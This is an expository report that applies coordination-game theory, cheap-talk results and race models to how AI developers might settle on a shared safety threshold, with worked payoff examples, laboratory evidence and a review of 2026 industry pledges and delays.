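# Coordinating on a shared safety standard through non-binding announcements and default rules

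## Two developers, two standards and the cost of a mismatch

In a coordination game, several agents each choose an action, and all of them do better if they choose the same one. Examples include two pedestrians who meet face to face and must pass on the same side, and two friends who forgot to say where they would meet. Choosing a technical standard is the same kind of problem, and economists were treating it this way by the 1980s. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, noted that his analysis of talk between rival firms would apply equally to firms choosing compatibility standards. Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, compared a committee that negotiates before anyone commits with a market in which one firm moves and the others follow. In their model, the committee is slower but more likely to end in agreement, and it performs better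 even after they count the value of speed.

Safety standards for artificial intelligence are a newer case. The companies that build the most capable AI systems have each written and published their own safety thresholds, which are levels of measured risk or capability at which a developer must apply a given safeguard. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with two rivals, Anthropic and Google, on a common standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Two weeks later six firms signed a voluntary accord at the White House and agreed to meet regularly to establish standards (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so the firms can discuss a shared threshold, but for now nothing they say about it binds them.

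A very small model is enough to start examining how much developers can settle through non-binding announcements, and when a rule set from outside could settle it instead.

### The game

Two AI developers, A and B, simultaneously adopt either a strict (S) or a lenient (L) threshold. Each would rather share a standard, but they may disagree about which one. A's private value for both adopting S is a number u between 0 and 1, and its value for both adopting L is 1 − u. B's values are v and 1 − v. If they adopt different thresholds (miscoordination), each gets 0.

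| | B adopts S | B adopts L |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts S** | A gets u, B gets v | both get 0 |
| **A adopts L** | both get 0 | A gets 1 − u, B gets 1 − v |

Suppose u is 0.8 and v is 0.4. If both adopt S, A gets 0.8 and B gets 0.4. If both adopt L, A gets 0.2 and B gets 0.6. B would prefer L, but 0.4 is still much better than 0.

The game comes from *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* by Heller and Kuzmics (2021), who had colluding firms and pedestrians in mind rather than AI developers. They call the two actions L and R, for left and right. This report keeps L but renames R to S.

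### Why a mismatch could hurt both

The zeros in the table need some defence. Why should two careful companies lose anything because their thresholds differ?

When developers use different standards, their results are hard to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the published thresholds for cyber risk. Google DeepMind's depends on how much expected harm a model adds, while OpenAI's "High" level depends on what the model can do. Anthropic's February 2026 policy has no cyber threshold. The same capability can therefore reach OpenAI's level without triggering Google DeepMind's. Companies also often rely on proprietary tests, so outsiders struggle to verify whether a model has met either threshold.

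A mismatch also complicates audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit partly as rigorous third-party evaluation of a developer's systems and practices "against relevant standards". With two standards, auditors need two sets of criteria and must do much of the work separately for each. A government or customer who reads both reports cannot easily rank the developers.

One developer's laxity can also undo the other's care. If A withholds a dangerous capability and B releases a comparable one, A gives up the benefits of release without protecting the public. Google DeepMind acknowledges this problem in its own framework, which Anterola and colleagues quote as saying that risk mitigation works for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

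This last loss falls mostly on the stricter developer, though, and the more lenient one might even benefit from the mismatch. That is the weakest point in giving both developers the same payoff of zero. Games in which one side gains by pressing ahead, such as the race that *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses, have a different structure and need separate treatment.

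Setting the payoff from a mismatch to zero is a harmless simplification. Heller and Kuzmics describe it as a normalisation of a low payoff. If a mismatch were worth 10 to everybody and agreement between 10 and 11, subtracting 10 from every payoff would change no decision. Other simplifications matter more. In the table, a mismatch is equally bad whichever developer is stricter, and never better than agreement on the standard a developer likes less. A developer that is stricter than its partner also counts as mismatched, whereas Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum that any company may exceed. The game fits best where the two developers need the same threshold for the same measurement, and less well where a common minimum would be enough.

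### What the developers know and what they can say

A few terms from game theory recur from here on.

An agent's *type* is the private information that determines what it wants. In this game, the type is a single number, u. A knows that u is 0.8, and B does not. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a job applicant who knows whether her ability is high or low, while the employer initially considers each equally likely.

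A type has a direction and an intensity. The *direction* is the standard the developer prefers, which is S if u is above one half and L if u is below it. The *intensity* is how strongly the developer prefers that standard, measured by how far u is from one half. Developers with types 0.55 and 0.95 both prefer S, but the first would give up very little by accepting L, while the second would give up nearly everything.

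*Cheap talk* means costless, non-binding and unverifiable messages sent before acting. Farrell and Rabin imagine two colleagues who want to eat together and are leaving the office in separate cars. One says, "I'm off to Eatery 2." She could still drive elsewhere, but her colleague has good reason to believe her because she would gain nothing by misleading him. A developer's announcement that "we prefer the strict threshold" may not deserve the same trust, because the two developers may want different things.

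A *Bayesian equilibrium* is a set of plans, one for each agent, that specify an action for every type the agent might have. In equilibrium, no type can raise its expected payoff by changing its own action while the other agent keeps to its plan. Suppose A and B both plan to adopt S whatever their types. A developer of type 0.1 dislikes this and gets only 0.1, but it would get 0 if it alone switched to L. It therefore keeps to S, as does every other type, so the plans form an equilibrium, though this doesn't guarantee that the outcome is good.

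A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class where every student arrives knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think she is the only one who knows. Once a student says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge. In the base game, the rules, the payoff table and the odds of each type are common knowledge between A and B, but the types themselves are private.

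### Three benchmarks

The figures below for the cost of a mismatch are calculated from the model, assuming that the types u and v are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The even spread is illustrative, not an estimate of what real developers want.

Suppose first that each developer silently follows its own preference. A developer adopts S if its type is above one half and L otherwise.

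- With probability 1/4 both prefer S. The types above one half average 3/4, so each developer gets 3/4 on average.
- With probability 1/4 both prefer L, and by the same reasoning each again gets 3/4.
- With probability 1/2 they prefer different standards, adopt different standards and get 0.

The average payoff is 1/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 0 = 3/8.

Under a fixed rule, every developer follows the same standard whatever anyone has announced. A developer of type u gets u if the rule is S and 1 − u if it is L, and both average 1/2. Either rule, even one chosen in advance by a coin toss, therefore beats independent judgement by 1/8 on average. This holds even though the rule does not depend on what developers prefer, so that under S a quarter of all pairs adopt S when both members would have preferred L.

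The third benchmark is a planner who can see both types and chooses for both developers to maximize the sum of their payoffs. Adopting S yields u + v in total, and adopting L yields 2 − u − v, so the planner picks S whenever u + v is above 1. If u is 0.8 and v is 0.4, the planner picks S because it yields a total of 1.2, compared with 0.8 under L.

The average takes one small trick:

1. Whichever standard the planner picks, the total equals 1 plus the distance between u + v and 1.
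2. That distance is the same as the distance between u and 1 − v.
3. Since v is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so is 1 − v. The distance is therefore the gap between two independent random points on a line of length 1.
4. Two such points cut the line into three pieces that are equally long on average, so the gap averages 1/3.
5. The total averages 1 + 1/3 = 4/3, or 2/3 for each developer.

Even the planner achieves an average payoff below 3/4, the average if every developer always got its preferred standard, because in half of all pairs the two developers prefer different standards. Adding up the payoffs assumes that one unit of A's value counts the same as one of B's, which the model builds in by making each developer's two values sum to 1.

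The gap between 1/2 and 2/3 is the developers' loss from a rule that does not depend on their types. Real negotiators cannot achieve the planner's result because they cannot see each other's intensity, but announcements combined with a default for disagreements recover three quarters of the gap.

### Choosing without talk

The 3/8 came from a plan that seems natural, but is it what two calculating developers would do in silence?

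Suppose A thinks that B will adopt L with probability p. A's expected payoff is (1 − u) × p if it adopts L and u × (1 − p) if it adopts S. The first is larger exactly when u is below p, so A should adopt L if its type, u, is below this cutoff and S otherwise.

If both developers use the same cutoff x, the chance that B adopts L is F(x), the share of types up to x. A's best cutoff equals that chance, so the plans form an equilibrium only if F(x) = x. Heller and Kuzmics use this condition to describe every symmetric equilibrium of the game without communication. The condition always holds at x = 0, where everyone adopts S, and at x = 1, where everyone adopts L. It may also hold at points in between.

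With evenly spread types the condition is no restriction at all. The share of types up to 0.3 is 0.3, the share up to 0.7 is 0.7, and every cutoff is an equilibrium. They are not equally good. The chance of a mismatch is 2x(1 − x) and the average payoff works out at (1 − x + x²)/2:

| Cutoff x | Types that adopt L | Chance of a mismatch | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1/4 | below 1/4 | 3/8 | 13/32 |
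| 1/2 | below 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| 3/4 | below 3/4 | 3/8 | 13/32 |
| 1 | all | 0 | 1/2 |

Following one's own preference is therefore an equilibrium, but it is the worst one in the table. It is also worse than every other cutoff between the two ends. The two best equilibria are the uniform ones at the ends, which have the same average payoff. However, a developer that knows its own type is not indifferent between them. Type 0.8, for example, gets 0.8 from one and 0.2 from the other.

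A and B therefore cannot settle on a standard by private calculation alone. A might adopt S because it expects everyone to adopt S, while B adopts L because it expects everyone to adopt L. Each choice is part of an equilibrium, but together they give both developers 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same difficulty in Thomas Schelling's case of a couple who lose each other in a department store. Robert should search the second floor only if he is confident enough that Liz will search it. She will search it only if she is confident enough that he will, which depends on what she thinks he expects of her, and so on indefinitely. Robert and Liz do not mind where they meet, but A and B prefer different standards, so each has a reason to hope that the other will give way.

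Heller and Kuzmics show that developers who face many such choices over time, and adjust to what others do, can drift away from the uniform rules. An equilibrium survives small disturbances only if the density of types at the cutoff, a measure of how closely they cluster there, is below one, the density of an even spread. If the cutoff rises a little, more developers adopt L, and the best reply is to raise one's own cutoff by the increase in the share adopting L. That increase is smaller than the original rise when the density is below one, so behaviour returns to the equilibrium, but larger when the density is above one, so the cutoff moves further away.

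Suppose 80 per cent of types lie below 0.25 or above 0.75, spread evenly within those two ranges, and the other 20 per cent are spread evenly between them. The density is then 1.6 near the ends and 0.4 in the middle. Only three equilibria remain: all adopt S, all adopt L, or each follows its own preference. Both uniform rules are unstable because a developer of type 0.02 that is meant to adopt S, for example, will adopt L if it even slightly suspects that others will. Only the third equilibrium is stable. In it, half of all pairs adopt different thresholds and the average payoff is about 0.41, compared with 0.5 under either uniform rule.

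## When agreeing on a safety standard is a coordination problem

Announcements and default rules can only help developers who prefer to match each other. In the game between A and B, both have this preference by assumption. For real developers, the best reply to a careful rival might be to be less careful, in which case they would not keep to a shared standard even if everyone had clearly announced it.

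### Three games

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each developer does better by undercutting, whatever the other does. Suppose two strict developers get 0.8 each and two lenient ones get 0.4 each. If one is strict and the other lenient, the lenient developer takes the strict one's customers and gets 1, while the strict one gets 0.

| | B adopts S | B adopts L |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts S** | both get 0.8 | A gets 0, B gets 1 |
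| **A adopts L** | A gets 1, B gets 0 | both get 0.4 |

If B adopts S, A gets 1 from L and 0.8 from S. If B adopts L, A gets 0.4 from L and nothing from S. A therefore does better with L whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both adopt L and get 0.4, although each would get 0.8 if both adopted S. Announcements don't change this, because a developer that believes its rival's promise to adopt S gains by breaking its own. A default rule fails for the same reason unless someone punishes departures from it, as a law such as the European Union's AI Act might.

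Suppose a lenient developer facing a strict one gets 0.6 rather than 1, perhaps because its risk of disaster offsets much of what it gains in sales. This change turns the game into a *stag hunt*, named after a story about hunters who can bring down a stag only together, though each can catch a hare alone.

| | B adopts S | B adopts L |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts S** | both get 0.8 | A gets 0, B gets 0.6 |
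| **A adopts L** | A gets 0.6, B gets 0 | both get 0.4 |

Mutual caution is now the best outcome for both, and neither gains by leaving it, but a party that is cautious alone still gets 0. If A thinks B will adopt S with probability q, then S is worth 0.8q to A and L is worth 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), so S is better when q is above 2/3. An announcement by B can therefore change A's choice if it raises q above 2/3. But A has some reason to doubt the announcement, because B would gain from A's caution even if B planned to adopt L.

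In a *battle of the sexes*, a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different activities. A and B are in the same position when their types are 0.8 and 0.4, as in the earlier example.

| | B adopts S | B adopts L |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts S** | A gets 0.8, B gets 0.4 | both get 0 |
| **A adopts L** | both get 0 | A gets 0.2, B gets 0.6 |

Each developer wants to know what the other will do, but each also has a reason to appear unwilling to compromise. Announcements can reveal their disagreement, and a default can then settle it without enforcement, because neither developer gains by departing from the default if the other follows it.

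### Two firms and a shared disaster

Which table fits AI developers depends on how much a firm gains and risks by pressing ahead. Fudenberg and Koh include both in one model. Each of two firms chooses a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

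Meanwhile, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle rises at a fixed speed g, which is slower than the speed at which a racing firm's capability rises. Fudenberg and Koh call this level the safety threshold, but we call it the "safe level" here because it is not a policy that a developer adopts. Whenever the more capable firm is above the safe level, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The chance of disaster per unit of time, called the hazard, stays the same or rises as that firm gets further above the safe level.

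Suppose the two firms start level with each other and with the safe level. They can *pace*, which means advancing together at speed g without any risk, or they can race. The result depends on how the hazard of racing compares with two cutoffs. (When the hazard varies along the way, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same, and call this the effective hazard.)

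The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β), which is how much faster profits grow when both firms race than when both pace. If the hazard is below this cutoff, racing is worth more to the firms than pacing. The firms then can't sustain pacing, because a firm that races sets the frontier itself and can secure at least the racing payoff whatever its rival does.

The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, is the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. It is larger than the lower cutoff because a lone slowdown, unlike a joint one, doesn't spare the firm the damage from its rival's extra capability. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, a firm with a small lead gains by slowing for a while even against a rival that always races, so universal racing is no longer an equilibrium.

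With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1:

| Effective hazard | Equilibria from a level start |
|---|---|
| below 0.5 | racing only |
| from 0.5 to 1 | racing and pacing |
| above 1 | pacing, but not universal racing |

The middle region is a stag hunt played out over time, in which both firms want to pace but neither wants to pace alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3. Per unit of initial profit, each firm gets 0.4 if both pace and about 0.345 if both race. A firm with a small lead gets only 0.340 if it slows down against a committed racer and resumes racing once the rival has caught up.

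If each firm sees the other's capability immediately, pacing is an equilibrium whenever it is worth more to the firms than racing, so the model contains no prisoner's dilemma. Below the lower cutoff, the firms race because racing is more profitable for them, and only people outside the two firms have reason to object. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits, and they note that any concern for wider losses would make pacing easier.

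Faster safety progress favours pacing. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the same α and β, the lower cutoff is 0.95 when the safe level rises at only g = 0.05, so the firms can only race. At g = 1/2 both outcomes are possible, and at g = 3/4 the upper cutoff falls to 0.5, so universal racing is no longer an equilibrium. A higher hazard also favours pacing, as does patience if the hazard grows with distance, because a patient firm gives more weight to the later and more dangerous stages of a race. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises gradually enough with distance, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm.

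The outcome also depends on the starting point. If the leading firm is already far above the safe level, it may race forever even in the regions where pacing is an equilibrium, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up growth while the risk continued.

### Why hidden capability makes pacing harder

Outsiders see the models a developer releases, but often not the ones it uses internally. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag, L, between building a model and deploying it. A firm that breaks an understanding to pace can race unseen for L. By the time its rival finds out, the firm has a lead of (1 − g)L, which the rival cannot remove by racing in response.

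With the constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers as before, their formula gives a longest tolerable lag of about 0.61, where one unit is the time a racing firm needs to add one unit of capability. If the lag is longer, the coordination problem becomes a dilemma: both firms still prefer joint pacing to joint racing, but each does even better by racing in secret while the other paces. Above the upper cutoff, joint pacing remains stable at any lag because a firm does not need the threat of retaliation to make pacing worthwhile.

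Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example to an outside evaluator working inside the company. Such an evaluator would shorten how long cheating goes unnoticed, which a bare announcement cannot do.

### A race between people

People may not behave like the firms in this model. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 338 entered the main analysis. Each played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more in that round, 2.4 units rather than 1 against a Safe rival and 2 rather than 0.6 against an Unsafe one.

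The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Losers ran no risk, so the danger was private rather than shared.

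Fernández Domingos and Han calculate what happens if each player simply picks Safe or Unsafe and sticks to it for the expected nine rounds. Two Safe players get 50 from the prize and 9 from the rounds, or 59 each. The other totals depend on the maximum risk:

| Player's own plan and rival's plan | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
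| Safe against Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe against Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

Which game the race is depends on the maximum risk. All-safe is an equilibrium if 59 is at least 121.6 × (1 − risk), which requires a maximum risk of at least about 0.515. All-unsafe is an equilibrium if 68 × (1 − risk) is at least 5.4, which requires a maximum risk of at most about 0.921. Between these values both are equilibria and the game is a stag hunt. Between about 0.132 and 0.515 it is a prisoner's dilemma, and below 0.132 two Unsafe players do better than two Safe ones.

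This division depends on players sticking to fixed plans. Once Fernández Domingos and Han allow plans that copy the rival's last move, always choosing Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels, because a rival can choose Unsafe once, play Safe from then on, and win by half a step with almost no risk. At 10 and 60 per cent risk, the only equilibria among their four plans lead to Unsafe play throughout. At 90 per cent, the only equilibrium is to start with Safe and then copy the rival's last move.

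The participants did not follow the incentives closely. They chose Unsafe in 64 per cent of decisions when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and in about 56 per cent when it was 60 or 90 per cent. With the two fixed plans, a player facing a maximum risk of 60 per cent would need to be about 68 per cent sure that their rival would choose Safe before choosing it too, while a player facing 90 per cent would need to be only 3 per cent sure. Yet behaviour in these two groups hardly differed. The researchers had preregistered the difference between the groups and participants' attitudes to risk as predictors, but neither was significant.

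Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe after a rival had done so, with odds about 2.4 times as high in the simpler version of the analysis. This fits a game in which people want to be careful only if others are, although it could also be retaliation.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Participants who were behind chose Unsafe more often if both players had just chosen Safe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models. Among those who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate is in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han found all these patterns in exploratory analyses and warn against reading them as causal. Their participants also could not make announcements before the race, so the experiment did not test whether doing so would have helped.

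### The call to pace the frontier

In 2026 the heads of AI companies began to describe their situation in similar terms. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* recounts their argument that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not agree on the remedy. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, thought the statement was valuable mainly for building shared awareness that coordination was needed.

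On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh list Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk among those who soon voiced support. The most specific promise was Anthropic's commitment to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, which Altman also pledged for OpenAI.

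None of this bound anyone to a slower pace. The voluntary White House accord that followed committed its signatories to external auditors, but as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out, it left the companies much of the control over what outsiders could see. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture, with which it already ran a joint business group, as its first embedded evaluator. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

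On 16 November OpenAI followed through on some of the promised access by signing agreements with four outside organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of Altman's pledge because assessors get only the access each evaluation needs.

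Development shows less sign of slowing. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and reported on 5 November that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei made his September appeal during METR's review, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him calling the delay "substantial", since US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal for flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human ability.

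The delay is the closest thing so far to a costly move, but rivals cannot easily check it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in an October filing to investors. Anthropic also kept releasing products in the meantime. This is the hidden lag from Fudenberg and Koh's model, but here it makes restraint hard to see, so rivals have little reason to show restraint in return.

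### Dilemma or coordination problem?

In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper on why competitors fail to cooperate, Dasdan (2025) argues that AI developers face a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that accelerates gains a decisive lead if its competitors hold back, and avoids becoming obsolete if they accelerate too. Each developer therefore does better by accelerating, even though all would prefer universal restraint. Repeated dealings can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma if the players are patient and can see each other's actions, but Dasdan argues that AI development does not meet these conditions.

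Amodei's second essay also somewhat supports this view. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) quotes him as saying that only law can ensure widespread compliance. If firms only needed to settle on the same standard, they would need a law less.

But Dasdan's argument is in tension with itself. Dasdan claims that even a likely winner should prefer restraint, because the winner of a race would probably deploy an unsafe system and be worse off for it. If a firm would also be worse off racing ahead of careful rivals, then accelerating is not the better choice when others hold back, and the game is closer to a stag hunt. This objection is not decisive, because a lone racer might have time to be careful. But it shows that the case for a dilemma depends on how large and how widely shared the danger is. The same factors separate the regions in Fudenberg and Koh's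 model.

The case for a coordination problem starts from that shared danger. A firm that expects a disaster to destroy its own business has a selfish reason to slow down if its rivals do, so we would expect it to support joint pacing publicly. But we would expect the same in a dilemma, because a firm that planned to race would also like its rivals to slow down, and could call for a general slowdown without giving anything up. We therefore cannot tell from the September statements which game the firms are playing. It would be much better evidence if a firm visibly held back and its rivals then did the same.

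Developers could face a dilemma over how fast to develop and, separately, a coordination problem over which safety threshold to share. Two firms that compete hard on speed may still both lose if auditors and customers cannot compare their safety tests.

The game between A and B can show when a developer would undercut a shared threshold. Suppose a lenient developer facing a strict one gets t instead of 0. If both have agreed on S, a developer of type u gets u by keeping to the agreement and t by undercutting it, so it keeps to S only if u is at least t. With evenly spread types and t = 0.2, one developer in five would undercut. B, whose type is 0.4, would keep to S. But if t rose above 0.4, perhaps because nobody could see which threshold B actually applied, B would undercut too, and no announcement or unenforced default would stop it.

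## What announcements can and cannot reveal

Suppose a mismatch does hurt both developers, so that neither wants to undercut the other. B must still decide whether to believe A's announcement.

### When a costless message is believable

Farrell and Rabin call a message *self-committing* if the sender would want to follow through on it once the listener believed it. A message is *self-signalling* if the sender wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

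Take the types 0.8 and 0.4 again, and let A announce that it will adopt S. If B believes this and adopts S, A gets 0.8 by keeping its word and 0 by breaking it, so the message is self-committing. If A secretly planned to adopt L, it would not want B to believe the announcement, because B would adopt S and both would get 0. The message is therefore self-signalling too. The same announcement does less well in the other two games from the previous section:

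| Game | Self-committing? | Self-signalling? |
|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | Yes: 0.8 for keeping its word, 0 for breaking it | Yes: a sender that plans L wants the listener to adopt L |
| Stag hunt | Yes: 0.8 for keeping its word, 0.6 for breaking it | No: a sender that plans L gets 0.6 if the listener adopts S and 0.4 if it adopts L |
| Prisoner's dilemma | No: 0.8 for keeping its word, 1 for breaking it | No: a sender that plans L gets 1 if the listener adopts S and 0.4 if it adopts L |

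A believable announcement by A is not enough to bring A and B to agree on a standard, however, because B can announce just as credibly that it will adopt L. If both make their announcements at the same time, they are no closer to agreement.

### Aumann's objection

In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that talk should be useless in a stag hunt. In his example, two players who both go for the stag get 9 each, and two who both go for hares get 7 each. If only one goes for the stag, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8. Even a player who plans to go for hares therefore wants the other to go for the stag (8 rather than 7), and will say "stag" to encourage it. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes Aumann's conclusion that an agreement to go for the stag "conveys no information about what the players will do".

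Farrell and Rabin accepted the logic but suspected that talk would work anyway. A sender who says "stag" and expects the listener to believe her does best by keeping her word, which gives her 9 rather than 8. Farrell had suggested in 1988 that the order of decisions might matter. If the sender has already chosen her action, she has an obvious motive to say "stag" whichever action she chose. If she speaks before choosing, it is less clear what the listener should think.

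Charness tested both ideas on students in Barcelona. In each of ten rounds, one member of a randomly matched pair marked on a slip of paper which action they intended to play, and then both chose. Two stag hunters got 90 each, two hare hunters got 70 each, and a hare hunter whose partner chose stag got 80. The lone stag hunter got 50, 10 or 0, depending on the session, but the amount made little difference once participants could send messages. Some other groups played without messages, and in others the sender chose an action before writing the message. Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma, with cooperation in place of stag, to check whether people were simply honouring what they had written.

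| Sessions | Messages saying "stag" | Choices of stag | Pairs in which both chose stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | – | 35% | 16% |
| Message, then choice | 95% | 91% | 86% |
| Choice, then message | 82% | 47% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message then choice | 79% | 10% | 2% |

When the message came first, it carried information. After a "stag" message, both sender and receiver chose stag about 94 per cent of the time. Senders were not just keeping a promise, because in the prisoner's dilemma most promised to cooperate and almost none did.

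The evidence also supports Farrell's point about order, though less strongly. Of the six groups in which senders chose before sending their messages, two settled on stag almost entirely, two on hare, and two were still divided after ten rounds. By the most conservative statistical test, these groups differed significantly from those in which the message came first, but not from those with no messages. A developer that announces a threshold it privately settled on months ago is more like the senders who chose first, so its rival has more reason to be wary.

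Two other experiments suggest that Aumann was partly right. *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) describes a stag hunt in which a player who hunts hare gets the same payoff whatever the partner does, and so has no reason to mislead the partner. In the last 11 of 22 rounds, both players chose stag in 0 per cent of pairs when neither could send a message, 53 per cent when one could and 90 per cent when both could.

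Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton compared that game with one in which a hare hunter does gain from a partner who chooses stag. According to Charness, when both players had announced stag, participants chose it 96 per cent of the time in the first game and only 50 per cent in the second. Charness reran the second game in Barcelona with one sender instead of two, and both players chose stag in 84 per cent of pairs. The motive to mislead therefore weakens messages in some settings and hardly matters in others. Charness could not tell whether the two experiments differed because of the number of senders, the use of paper rather than computers, or the participants.

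### Why direction is easier to reveal than intensity

So far the messages have been about plans. A and B might instead announce their types and then use the planner's rule from the first section, which is to adopt S if u + v is above 1 and L otherwise. If both were honest, each would get 2/3 on average.

The announcements would not be honest. Suppose B reports its type, v, honestly and A's type is 0.6. If A is honest too, they adopt S whenever v is above 0.4, which happens with probability 0.6, and A's expected payoff is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If A claims to be type 1, they always adopt S, and A gets 0.60. A gains 0.08 by lying, but B's average payoff falls from 0.74 to 0.50.

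Almost every type has the same incentive to exaggerate. A developer of type u that reports r expects a payoff of ur + (1 − u)(1 − r). This rises with r if u is above one half and falls with r if u is below it, so developers that prefer S claim to be type 1 and developers that prefer L claim to be type 0. Once everyone does this, a report reveals whether a developer prefers S or L, but not how strongly.

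Lying about which standard it prefers is much less attractive to a developer. Suppose each developer says which standard it prefers, and they adopt any standard that both name. A developer that prefers S but names L prevents an agreement on S if its partner also prefers S, and helps bring about L if its partner prefers L.

When two parties announce different standards and have no rule for resolving the difference, each must either insist on its own standard or give way. They match only if exactly one gives way. They end up with different standards if both insist, or if both give way and each switches to the other's.

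When types are evenly spread, the equilibrium that treats the two developers alike has each insist if its preferred standard is worth more than 2/3 to it. Among developers who disagree, that value is evenly spread between 1/2 and 1, so a third give way and two thirds insist. A developer at the cutoff is indifferent because it gets 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 on average from insisting and 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 from giving way. In the running example, A insists because S is worth 0.8 to it, B gives way because L is worth only 0.6 to it, and they adopt S. If A's type were 0.6, both would give way and get 0.

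Pairs that disagree therefore mismatch with probability 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9. Since half of all pairs disagree, the overall mismatch probability is 5/18, or about 0.28, compared with 0.5 when each side follows its own preference without an announcement. The average payoff rises from 0.375 to about 0.51, just above the 0.5 from a fixed rule. Every type does best here by truthfully announcing its direction.

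However, that honesty depends partly on how common each preference is. If nine in ten developers preferred L, A with type 0.6 would expect 0.40 from saying L but only about 0.30 from saying S, because saying S would usually lead to a disagreement. Heller and Kuzmics show that in equilibria that no further talk could improve, developers reveal only which standard they prefer and never end up on different standards.

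### More rounds of talk

A and B could also keep talking until one of them gives way. Farrell modelled this in 1987 for two players who know each other's preferences, and Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, sets out how the model works:

1. In each round, both players simultaneously name the action they intend to take.
2. If the two announcements fit together, the players believe them and act on them.
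3. If not, they ignore that round and try again.
4. If the last round fails too, they choose without any agreement.

Farrell assumes that nothing identifies either player as the one who should give way, so both use the same plan. Suppose A's type is 0.6 and B's is 0.4, and both know this. Each gets 0.6 from its preferred standard and 0.4 from the other.

Without announcements, each side insists on its own standard with probability 0.6. Insisting then has an expected value of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and giving way has an expected value of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so neither side can do better by changing its choice. They end up with different standards with probability 0.52.

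With one round of announcements, each developer expects the 0.24 it would get without talk if the round fails. Let p be the chance that the other developer names its own standard. Naming one's own standard pays 0.24p + 0.6(1 − p), and naming the other's pays 0.4p + 0.24(1 − p). These are equal when p is 9/13, or about 0.69, which gives each developer 0.351. With two rounds, 0.351 replaces 0.24 as the payoff if the first round fails, and so on for more rounds.

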